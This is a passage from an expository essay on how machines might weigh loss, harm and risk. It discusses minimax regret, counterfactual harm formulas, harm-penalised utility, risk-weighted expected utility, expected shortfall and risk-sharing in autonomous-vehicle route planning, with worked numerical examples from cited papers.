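The weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option is rejected. Suppose the system could also send a rescue crew to break down the door, at a loss of 9 if the man is asleep and 0.5 if he has fallen. The lowest available loss after a fall drops from 4 to 0.5, so the worst regret for choosing the neighbour rises from 1 to 4.5, while the worst regret for choosing the ambulance stays at 4. The system therefore rejects the crew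 but switches from the neighbour to the ambulance, although the losses for both are unchanged. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) studies rules of this kind through axioms, which are general requirements for a decision rule. One plausible requirement, which minimax loss satisfies and minimax regret does not, is that adding an option should not reorder the existing ones.

A designer can also supply the missing probabilities. Treating the two states as equally likely gives expected losses of 5 for waiting, 4 for the ambulance and 3 for the neighbour. But the result depends on how the designer counts states. If she lists a fall in each of four rooms separately, the chance of a fall becomes 4/5, and the ambulance has the lowest expected loss, at 4 against 4.2 for the neighbour. TU Delft also describes a rule due to Leonid Hurwicz that mixes the best and worst cases using a coefficient of optimism.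 The coefficient describes the designer's temperament, but the rule uses it in place of an unknown fact about the old man.

It is usually more helpful to ask how far the probability would have to move to change the choice. With the losses in the table, waiting is best if the chance of a fall is below 1/6, the neighbour is best between 1/6 and 3/4, and the ambulance is best above 3/4. A designer who knows only that the chance lies between 5 and 30 per cent can compare the options at the top of that range, where each option's expected loss is at its highest. Waiting then costs 3.0, the ambulance 4.0 and the neighbour 2.2, so she should have the system send the neighbour if she wants to guard against the least favourable figure. (Expected shortfall, which averages the losses in a chosen worst fraction of cases, is a compromise between the average and the worst case for designers who do have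 probabilities.)

### Suffering, harm and failing to benefit

Negative utilitarianism gives the reduction of suffering priority over the increase of happiness. Karl Popper suggested something close to it in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), as a guide for public policy. In its strict form, only suffering counts. If an outing would give ten residents of a care home 5 units of pleasure each and give an eleventh a headache worth −1, the ordinary total is +49. A strict negative utilitarian machine would still cancel the trip, because going has a loss of 1 and cancelling has a loss of 0.

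R. N. Smart replied to Popper in 1958 that if only suffering counted, a ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it. The objection is especially serious for a machine, which may lack the inhibitions that would stop a human ruler. A weaker version of the view also counts happiness but gives suffering several times as much weight. If suffering counts double, a life with 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering is worth 40, so ending it is a loss.

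Even the strict version fits the equivalence between loss and utility, because if the designer defines utility as the negative of suffering, minimising expected suffering is the same as maximising expected utility. Harm is a different kind of quantity, because whether someone has been harmed depends on how they would have fared otherwise as well as on how they are.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a standard example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Defining loss as regret counts every missed chance to benefit someone, whereas defining it as harm counts only a fall below a baseline that the designer has to choose. If Batman were a professional golfer who had given Robin, his caddie, new clubs every season, Robin could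 reasonably complain about not getting them this time. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one.

The choice of baseline can reverse a medical decision. Beckers and colleagues compare a drug that keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, and surgery that either cures her, with a utility of 1, or kills her, with a utility of 0. If the chance of death is 0.1, surgery has the higher expected utility, at 0.9. If harm is the shortfall below full health, the drug causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so surgery is again better. But if the patient has lived contentedly on the drug for years and 0.5 is the baseline, the drug causes no harm and surgery causes an expected harm of 0.05, so a machine that minimises harm would leave her on the drug.

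A harm baseline also offers a reply to the organ objection. Beckers and colleagues use the present health of the man and the five patients as the baseline. Killing the healthy man for his organs then harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody, so a machine that minimises harm spares him. This result depends on the choice of baseline. If the patients' baseline were a healthy life, leaving them to die would count as five harms, and the machine would again have to compare five harms with one.

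### Measuring harm against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the ordinary idea of being worse off than one would have been into a formula. The designer names a default action, such as giving no treatment. Suppose the machine takes action a instead and the outcome is y. Leaving out details of the patient and the setting, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* given a and y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

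Here y\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and its probability depends on what actually happened after a. The term max(0, …) sets the harm to zero in cases where the default would have been no better. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. To find the expected harm of an action before taking it, the machine averages h over the action's possible outcomes.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway, so its recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. The recovery rates are equal, but nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it. If the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated, half of those who die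 after Treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

| Option | Recovery | Benefit | Harm | Recovery minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which is exactly how far each one raises the recovery rate above 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds:

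EU(a) − EU(default) = expected benefit of a − expected harm of a

For any single pair of outcomes, either the benefit or the harm is zero, and benefit minus harm equals the difference in utility. Averaging over all the pairs gives the equation. If one action has K more harm and K more benefit than another, the two have the same expected utility, so a machine that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Harm still counts in its decisions, but an equal benefit cancels it. This is a fault only if harming people is worse than failing to benefit them by the same amount. Many doctors believe it is, though a strict utilitarian would disagree.

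To make a machine averse to harm, they replace utility with a harm-penalised utility:

V = U − λh

If λ is 0, this is ordinary utility. In general, the machine accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit, so when λ is 1 it requires at least two. The last column of the table uses λ = 1, and Treatment 1 now ranks first.

Richens and colleagues used real trial data to model how patients' symptoms respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the default. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, but with λ at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. In the model, a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the treatment effect. Near the best average dose, small improvements in symptoms bring large increases in harm.

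Aversion to harm differs from aversion to uncertain results. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once λ is above about 12. Its penalty excludes the market's ordinary fluctuations, because they would have happened anyway.

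Richens and colleagues also consider objectives that depend only on the context, the action and its outcome, as most machine learning rewards do. They prove that if the user's utility depends enough on outcomes, then for any such objective there is some change in the environment under which maximising the objective leads to a needlessly harmful action, even if the system can retrain. An action is needlessly harmful if another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely.

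### Objections and a rival definition

Beckers and colleagues object that the formula can never count an action as harmful if that action is the default. A doctor who follows the guidelines may give a standard drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction, and if that drug is the default, the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and implies no moral approval, so one can also compare the drug with no treatment and get a positive harm. This is a good reply for someone investigating a death, who can make several comparisons, but a machine choosing a drug needs one baseline, and somebody has to select it beforehand.

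If the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Beckers and colleagues consider this unacceptable, since a machine that minimised harm would then choose no treatment over Treatment 2. But a machine that maximised harm-penalised utility would withhold Treatment 2 only if λ were above 3, because no treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. The aripiprazole study used a λ of 100, so a designer cannot safely reuse a value of λ from one problem in another.

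The simple comparison also fails when something else would have caused the same damage. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that has to guess which of two camps belongs to rebels who are about to massacre the refugees in the other, and it bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so the comparison with doing nothing shows no harm, even though the drone killed them. Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by measuring only the direct effect of an action and holding fixed how other agents respond to it. Their critics object that this leaves the modeller too free to choose which effects to include.

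The rival definition replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when another available action could have led to a better one. The amount of harm is the gap between the actual utility and either the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. "Causes" has a technical sense that lets the modeller hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, so it covers the drone's victims.

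Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default for the two treatments and find that Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent of patients, because it causes every death that follows it. Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent, because 20 per cent die after it and Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them. Treating nobody harms 46 per cent, because half the patients die and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92 per cent of them.

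Richens and colleagues think it is wrong to call Treatment 1 harmful when no patient does worse on it than with no treatment, and they point out that drug trials usually compare a medicine with a placebo. They also argue that the rival definition classes some harmless decisions as harmful. In one of their examples, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy marksman shoots the soldier. A second marksman would have shot him if the officer had tried, yet under the rival definition the officer harmed him. They add that calculating harm under that definition soon becomes intractable as the number of variables grows, whereas their own formula works with a continuous range of doses. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models of harm to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility.

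The disagreement is partly about the purpose of measuring harm. A regulator licensing a drug wants to know whether it leaves patients worse off than no drug would, while a patient's family wants to know whether the hospital deprived her of care she was entitled to expect. A care robot is responsible for its patient, so doing nothing is too lenient a baseline for judging its actions, though that baseline may be right for a delivery robot that happens to pass someone in the street.

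Loss also depends on which actions are listed as available. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The car is designed to give a driver 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, and injures him. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob far more. Bob compares it with being alerted, because he believes he could then have swerved and escaped unhurt. The definition makes clear what they disagree about, but it can't be used to determine whether Bob is as good a driver as he thinks.

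### What data can show about harm

The harm of 0.1 from Treatment 2 assumes that the allergy is unrelated to the chance of recovering untreated. The harm would be 0 if every allergic patient would have died anyway, and 0.2 if every one would have recovered. Trial results would be the same in all three cases, because no patient can be both treated and left untreated. A designer who uses harm-penalised utility should therefore test the choice at both ends of the range. Here Treatment 1 is at least as good as Treatment 2 across the whole range, for any positive λ.

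Comparing treatments two at a time can also lead in a circle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example of latent tuberculosis with six outcomes, from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6). Without treatment, a sixth of patients have outcome 1 and the rest have outcome 4. With strong antibiotics, half have outcome 2 and half have outcome 5. With weak antibiotics, five-sixths have outcome 3 and a sixth have outcome 6. The paper's rule is to switch if the new treatment makes at least as many patients better off as worse off. This rule leads from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and from strong to weak. It then leads back to no treatment, because between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. If each outcome's utility is its number, every option has an expected utility of 3.5.

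One problem with the rule is that it counts how many people are worse off but ignores by how much. The harm-penalised utility does measure the size of each harm, but the expected utilities in this example are equal, so any switch does as much harm as good. If the baseline is the patient's current treatment, a machine with any positive λ will never switch, and two identical patients could stay on different treatments for ever because they started on different ones.

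Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, show that an agent can care about what would have happened and still be coherent. Its preferences satisfy the standard consistency axioms of expected utility theory if they rank complete descriptions of what would happen under every action. Preferences can become circular when the baseline for comparison changes with the options on offer. A designer can avoid this by fixing one baseline for the whole list of options, which gives each option a single score.

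Koch and colleagues also discuss an objection from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who imagine a choice between two games of Russian roulette, with chances of death of 1/6 and 1/7. If the two results are independent, moving from the first game to the second saves a player who would have died with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 1/7, and kills one who would have survived with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If a life saved by the move has half the weight of a life lost through it, the weighted benefit is 3/42 and the harm is 5/42, so the rule favours the more dangerous game. That seems absurd, but Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge choosing between releasing people before trial and imposing cash bail. Bail would prevent the rearrest of 14 per cent and cause the rearrest of another 12 per cent. A judge might reasonably give extra weight to harm done by the state. In both cases the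 extra weight leads to a worse result overall, so anyone who sets λ above zero should say how much worse a result they would accept.

### Prediction error and moral loss

In machine learning, "loss" usually means the error that training reduces. Ravikumar, in *Ethical Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence*, separates this from the loss from acting on a prediction. A model of share prices has a training loss that measures how far its forecasts are from the real prices. The decision to buy or sell has a different loss, which depends on the investor's risk-adjusted return.

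Suppose two models examine 1,000 brain scans, of which 20 show an operable tumour. A false alarm leads to a second scan and has a moral loss of 1, and a missed tumour has a moral loss of 100.

| Model | Missed tumours | False alarms | Accuracy | Moral loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 98% | 1,010 |
| Y | 1 | 79 | 92% | 179 |

Model X makes a quarter as many errors as Y but causes more than five times as much loss. Y is better whenever a missed tumour is more than about 7.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A program that reported every scan as clear would be as accurate as X and have a moral loss of 2,000.

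The designer can correct this without putting the moral loss into the training. A model can learn to estimate the probability p of a tumour, and a separate rule can order a second scan whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above about 1 per cent. A rule that maximised accuracy would order one only when p was above 50 per cent. Separating the two steps also lets a hospital change how bad it considers a missed tumour without retraining the model, provided that the model's probability estimates are reliable near the 1 per cent threshold.

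Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who dies after a system that is more accurate than human doctors overlooks her tumour. Her family objects that a human doctor would probably have found it. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Showing that the system has a lower total loss does not resolve this dispute, because the total does not show which patients a human doctor would have saved.

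## Choosing how the machine treats risk and who bears it

After defining loss, a designer has to decide how the machine should compare a certain loss with an uncertain one, and how much it should matter who faces the uncertainty. A machine that maximises expected utility chooses by the average result alone, and who bears a risk does not affect its choice as long as the total stays the same.

### Risk neutrality and diminishing marginal utility

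An agent is risk neutral if it cares only about the expected value of an option, and risk averse if it will accept a lower expected value to avoid worse outcomes. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate the difference with three bets. One is a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1, and another is a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The last is a lottery that has a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million and otherwise loses 1. If the payoffs are amounts of utility, each bet is worth 4.5 on average, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no preference among them.

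Payoffs must be measured in utility rather than money because expected utility theory can explain some cautious choices. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, considers someone who prefers a guaranteed £100 to a 50 per cent chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. The usual explanation is diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. If the utility of money is its square root, the guaranteed £100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 17.3, or about 8.7. This person is risk averse about money but risk neutral about utility.

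The explanation does not carry over to lives. A designer who thinks the third life saved matters as much as the first has to count all three equally, and a machine that maximises the expected total will then gamble with lives whenever the gamble has the better average outcome. Thoma calls caution about value itself "pure" risk aversion, which such a machine cannot have. She points out that designers of artificial agents normally write down an objective and have the machine maximise its expected value, which makes the machine risk neutral even if nobody has thought about how it should treat risk.

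Some economists use "utility" for whatever numbers represent a person's consistent preferences. Under that definition, a designer could make the machine cautious by setting its utility to the square root of the number of lives saved. But an assessor could not then tell whether the machine was averse to risk or gave the third life saved less value than the first. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep utility and risk attitude separate for a similar reason.

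### One rescue or a hundred

Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the machine acts for, and she calls the problem of deciding this the moral proxy problem. The machine may act for a low-level agent, such as its user or the person who would otherwise have made the choice, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who settles many such choices at once.

In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1 the team will save one person for certain, and at Accident 2 it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. A risk-neutral machine sends the team to Accident 2, because it would save 1.5 people there on average. She thinks many people would choose Accident 1 and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Her case is stronger if the chance of saving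 three people at Accident 2 is only 34 per cent, because a risk-neutral machine would still send the team there to save an average of 1.02 people.

In the other example, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average (0.002 against 0.003), but Thoma expects that many people would stay in lane to rule out any chance of killing two people.

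She then asks what a high-level agent should choose if the same decision will arise 100 times in the rescue case and 100,000 times on the road, and the results are independent. The last column gives her probabilities, recalculated from the binomial distribution.

| Policy | Average result | Unusual result | Thoma's probability | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident 2, 100 times | 150 saved | Fewer than 100 saved | Under 0.5% | 0.04% |
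| Stay in lane, 100,000 times | 300 killed | Fewer than 250 killed | Under 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Change lanes, 100,000 times | 200 killed | More than 250 killed | About 0.7% | 0.7% |

One of Thoma's figures is slightly too low, but this does not affect her argument. Always choosing Accident 1 would save exactly 100 people, so the riskier policy is almost certain to do better. In the driving case, if the results of the two policies are independent, always changing lanes has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing more people than always staying. Thoma concludes that caution in the single case becomes unreasonable when someone decides all the cases together.

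However, a hundred repetitions are not always enough. If the chance of success at Accident 2 is 34 per cent, going there every time still has a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100 people. The choice would have to arise about 27,000 times before that policy had less than a 1 per cent chance of doing worse than the safe one. The argument therefore depends on both how often the choice arises and how much better the risky option is on average.

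Thoma thinks neither perspective is always right. Users are closer to the harm and may feel responsible for it, and reasonable people disagree about risk, so there is a case for letting each machine follow its user's attitude to risk. But designers settle thousands of choices at once, and a cautious setting would almost certainly lead to more deaths. Choosing the high-level perspective also gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make.

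The people in danger also have an interest in the choice. Suppose someone is equally likely to be the person at the roadside or either of the two people in the other car. Her chance of dying is 0.1 per cent if the car stays in lane and 0.067 per cent if it changes. However cautious she is, she has no reason to prefer the higher chance of death. Staying in lane reflects the caution of the driver, who does not want to cause two deaths. A user's attitude to risk is therefore a weak basis for the decision when strangers bear the risk, and a much stronger one when the machine is investing the user's own savings.

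### When copies of a program fail together

A hundred copies of one program share the same code and often the same map, so they tend to make the same mistakes, whereas a hundred human coordinators make different ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the map has a fault that sends teams to the wrong place at accidents like Accident 2. The teams' chance of success is 5 per cent with the fault and 55 per cent without it. The overall chance is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.5, so the chance of success for any single rescue is the same as before.

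The average over 100 rescues is still 150 lives. But the chance of saving fewer than 100 people rises from 0.04 per cent to 10 per cent, because the teams save only about 15 if the fault occurs. Even over a million rescues, the chance of saving fewer than one person per rescue would still be 10 per cent. A risk-neutral designer would still choose Accident 2. But Thoma's argument that a cautious designer should do the same no longer applies, because it relies on the better result being almost certain.

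Watching the early results is a partial remedy. The probability of ten failures in a row is 60 per cent if the map is faulty and about 0.03 per cent if it is not, so a centre that checked could change its policy after ten rescues. This does not help when all the copies act at once, as trading programs may.

Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a bet that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse it once but accept it 100 times. (The average gain is $125 a toss, not the $250 given in the paper.) With 100 separate coins, the chance of losing money overall is about 7 per cent. If 100 copies of a program all bet on the same coin, the chance is 50 per cent, and the loss is $75,000. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that automation may make people act more like risk-neutral agents by giving them more chances to bet, but warn that automated systems are often correlated.

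### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

A designer who wants some pure risk aversion can use the theory that Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, calls risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to do at least as well as, and adds each possible improvement in turn. With outcomes ordered from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), the formula is

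REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of at least xᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), for i from 2 to n

The risk function r turns a probability into a weight. It never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less than they would under expected utility, so the agent is risk averse.

Buchak's example is a choice between a stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up with four possible results. The start-up has a 0.2 chance of a utility of 1, a 0.5 chance of 4, a 0.29 chance of 6 and a 0.01 chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, just above that of the job. With r(p) = p² its value is

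1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

so the risk-averse agent takes the job.

With the same function, a rescue machine would value Accident 2 at 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 and so go to Accident 1. On the road, staying in lane scores −1 + 0.997² = −0.006 and changing lanes scores −2 + 0.999² × 2 = −0.004, so the car changes lanes, as a risk-neutral one would. To make the car stay using a power of p, the designer has to raise the exponent from 2 to about 480. A machine with that setting would choose saving one person for certain over a 99 per cent chance of saving 100. The cautious choice therefore requires far more risk aversion in the road example than in the rescue example, although Thoma's two examples look alike.

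Buchak's case for the theory draws on choices that expected utility cannot explain, the best known being the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No set of utilities fits both preferences, because each choice is about whether to give up an 11 per cent chance of $1 million for a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Risk-weighted utility can fit both. If r(p) = p² and nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the certain million has a value of 1 and the first gamble 0.99, while the chance of $5 million has a value of 0.02 and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million 0.012. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* lists two other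 responses to the paradox: calling the preferences irrational, or redescribing the outcomes so that expected utility fits them.

The main objection to the theory is that its advice depends on how the agent groups its choices. A machine with r(p) = p² that takes the rescues one at a time chooses Accident 1 every time and saves 100 people. If it evaluates the 100 independent rescues as a single choice, with the same attitude to risk, it values the riskier policy at about 142 lives and so chooses that policy. Requiring the machine always to consider the longest course of action open to it would make it behave almost like a risk-neutral machine when the risks are independent, while requiring it to consider each choice separately would make it follow a policy that it would reject as a whole.

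Thoma and Weisberg (2019) make a related criticism in *No escape from Allais*. They argue that the theory applies only when outcomes include everything that matters to the agent, and that it then struggles to explain the usual Allais choices, because even a certain million becomes part of a life that is uncertain in other ways. In a reply to two other critics, Buchak maintains that her theory describes rational agents but accepts that their arguments show some of its drawbacks. One of these critics, Rachael Briggs, says that agents who follow the theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. This matters to a programmer because a machine that cannot evaluate one rescue without considering all the others has far more to compute.

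### Setting an agent's attitude to risk

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two ways to set the risk attitude of an AI agent that acts for a user. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude, whereas developers set the attitudes of off-the-shelf tools and the user picks one from a menu. They favour the menu, partly because a user's attitude is hard to measure. In one set of lottery experiments, between 56 and 81 per cent of people were risk averse, but estimates for the same person vary with the method and the setting, and even the order of people from most to least cautious can change.

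They therefore advise against fitting a precise formula to people's answers about imaginary lotteries. Instead, a developer can ask users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and match them to a broad class of agent. An agent for average users might plan to reach the airport three hours before an international flight, while one for the most cautious users would allow six hours and one for the boldest would allow one hour. The agent can then learn from what the user does, but it should not apply what it learns about flights to decisions about health or money.

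Clatterbuck and colleagues model the menu of risk settings on the portfolios that investment firms offer. In one firm's illustration, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent, and to $892,028 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend that developers publish track records like these, state clearly what the user and the developer are each responsible for, and refuse to offer reckless settings.

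When the developer does not know the user's attitude to risk, Buchak suggests assuming the most risk-averse attitude within reason. In her example, a driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to mend the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that a client also has grounds for complaint if an over-cautious adviser deprives him of gains. Treating a loss as worse than a missed gain of the same size already assumes risk aversion, so it cannot be a neutral reason for a cautious default.

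A cautious setting can also endanger other people. In one example, a passenger is very risk averse about being late, so the car drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. An instruction to be cautious is incomplete unless it specifies which losses to be cautious about and who would bear them.

### Averaging the worst cases

Expected shortfall is the average loss within a chosen worst fraction of cases. It equals the ordinary expected loss when that fraction is 100 per cent and approaches the worst-case loss as the fraction shrinks.

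In the rescue example, always going to Accident 2 saves an average of about 124 people in the worst tenth of results for 100 independent rescues, compared with 100 under the safe policy. With the faulty map, the worst tenth are the cases where the fault is present, and the average is 15. A designer who used expected shortfall at 10 per cent would therefore choose Accident 2 if the results were independent and Accident 1 if the copies could fail together. She has to apply the measure to the whole set of rescues, because nobody survives in the worst tenth of results for a single visit to Accident 2.

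Programs usually calculate expected shortfall by minimising over a threshold t. If L is the loss and q is the worst fraction,

ES = min over t of [t + (1/q) × average of max(L − t, 0)]

If losses of −3, −2, 0, 1 and 4 are equally likely and q = 0.4, the two worst losses, 1 and 4, average 2.5. At the threshold t = 1, the formula also gives 1 + 2.5 × 3/5 = 2.5, and no other threshold gives a lower value.

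In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) apply this idea to machine learning. They calculate a moral score for each case and add a penalty, based on the lowest scores, to a neural network's usual training loss. They tested the method on records of 770 graduate school applicants and 32,582 loan applicants.

Neither dataset contains moral information, so formulas derive it from the existing columns. For admissions, the severity of a rejection is the average of the applicant's test score and grades. The duration of its effects depends on grades and the university's rating, and is halved for applicants without research experience. For loans, severity is the amount requested divided by income, and the effects last longer for people with short employment and credit histories. The score also includes utility, principles upheld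 or violated, and intention. The designer can weight these features to reflect consequentialism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics.

Aijaz and colleagues say that other users could reasonably choose different formulas, but some of their own choices conflict with the theory behind them. "Intention" is supposed to mean the moral intention of whoever performs the action, here the university or the bank, but they measure it by the applicant's personal statement and research experience, or by the purpose of the loan. Most of the admissions features also rise with grades, so the "morally worst" cases are largely the weakest applicants, who are not necessarily the people a wrong decision would hurt most.

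The formula for the penalty has a sign error. As printed, it is

EMS = min over τ of [τ + 1/(1 − θ) × average of max(τ − score, 0)]

Higher moral scores are better, so the loss is the negative of the score, and the first term should be −τ. With +τ, the formula has no minimum. If the five scores are 3, 2, 0, −1 and −4, a threshold of −10 gives −10, a threshold of −1,000 gives −1,000, and the result keeps falling without limit as the threshold falls. The fraction should be 1/θ instead of 1/(1 − θ), because Aijaz and colleagues describe θ as the share of worst cases. They also report results for θ = 1, where 1/(1 − θ) would require dividing by zero.

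Even with these errors corrected, the formula has a bigger problem because the penalty does not include the network's predictions. The scores come from each applicant's record before training begins, so the penalty is the same whatever the network predicts. Adding a constant to the loss cannot change what the network learns. The published results change with θ, so the program must have done something that the formula does not describe.

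| Model | Admissions accuracy | Loans accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 98.30% | 91.94% |
| With penalty, θ = 0.05 | 97.38% | 91.03% |
| With penalty, θ = 0.08 | 94.11% | 89.01% |
| With penalty, θ = 1 | 58.16% | 79.46% |
| Moral score overrides the network | 57.86% | 69.46% |

Aijaz and colleagues conclude that a small θ adds ethical competence with little loss of performance. But the accuracy figures measure only agreement with a set of labels. The researchers made a second version of each dataset, in which an applicant is accepted if the moral score reaches a threshold. A model that does well on those labels has learned to reproduce the score, so using them to test its ethics would be circular. If the original labels are the standard, lower accuracy shows only that the score disagrees with past decisions, and either could be wrong. They expect the override to have the highest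 ethical competence, but that is true only if the score is already right. An independent test would need judgments from people who had not seen the score, or evidence of how the decisions affected the applicants.

### Equal totals and unequal chances

Expected shortfall measures how bad the total loss can get, but two options with the same total can still differ in who bears the risk. Thoma illustrates a common objection to expected utility with a machine that cannot avoid harming one of two people, where either harm would be equally bad. If each harm counts as a loss of 1, choosing one person to harm and tossing a fair coin both have an expected loss of 1. The theory therefore treats these options as equally good, although most people would think the coin toss fairer.

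A designer can answer the simplest form of the objection by having the machine break ties at random. This is worth doing because a program that always takes the first name on a list will harm the same person every time the choice recurs. But exact ties are rare. If harming Ann has a loss of 1 and harming Ben has a loss of 1.01, the machine will harm Ann every time, even though tossing a coin would add only 0.005 to the expected loss. A designer who cares about equal chances has to specify how much extra loss she would accept for them.

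In Thoma's road example, staying in lane gives one person at the roadside a 0.3 per cent chance of dying, and changing lanes gives two other people a 0.1 per cent chance each. A risk-neutral designer would favour changing lanes, and so would one who wanted to limit the risk to any one person. Only aversion to a large number of deaths at once favours staying, which leaves the person at the roadside with three times the risk that either of the others would face.

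### Sharing risk on the road

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a route planner that considers how risk is distributed among road users. At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates everyone's risk on each one by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate, based on American crash data, depends on mass, speed, angle of impact and whether the person is in a vehicle, but not on age or sex. The planner rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better one exists, and chooses the remaining path with the lowest value on its cost function.

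The cost includes comfort and travel time as well as risk. The risk part is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where each w is a weight. J_B is the average risk across road users, which is the utilitarian part. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability, raised to a power of at least 1. J_R reduces the weight given to people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. (The published equation has J_B in place of J_R at the end, which must be a misprint because the average risk would then cancel out.)

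Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in three ways, and the worst possible harm is the same in all three. The risks below are invented and given in thousandths, and the weights are equal.

| Path | Risk to car | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 9 | 14.5 |
| Wide pass | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Fast pass | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

A planner that minimised only average risk would choose the close pass. With the equality term it chooses the wide one, which moves some of the risk from the cyclist to the car. But if an oncoming lorry rules out the wide pass, the planner chooses the fast pass over the close one, although the fast pass is more dangerous for both the cyclist and the car. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer can avoid it by making the planner discard, before it calculates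 the cost, any path that is worse for everyone than another available path.

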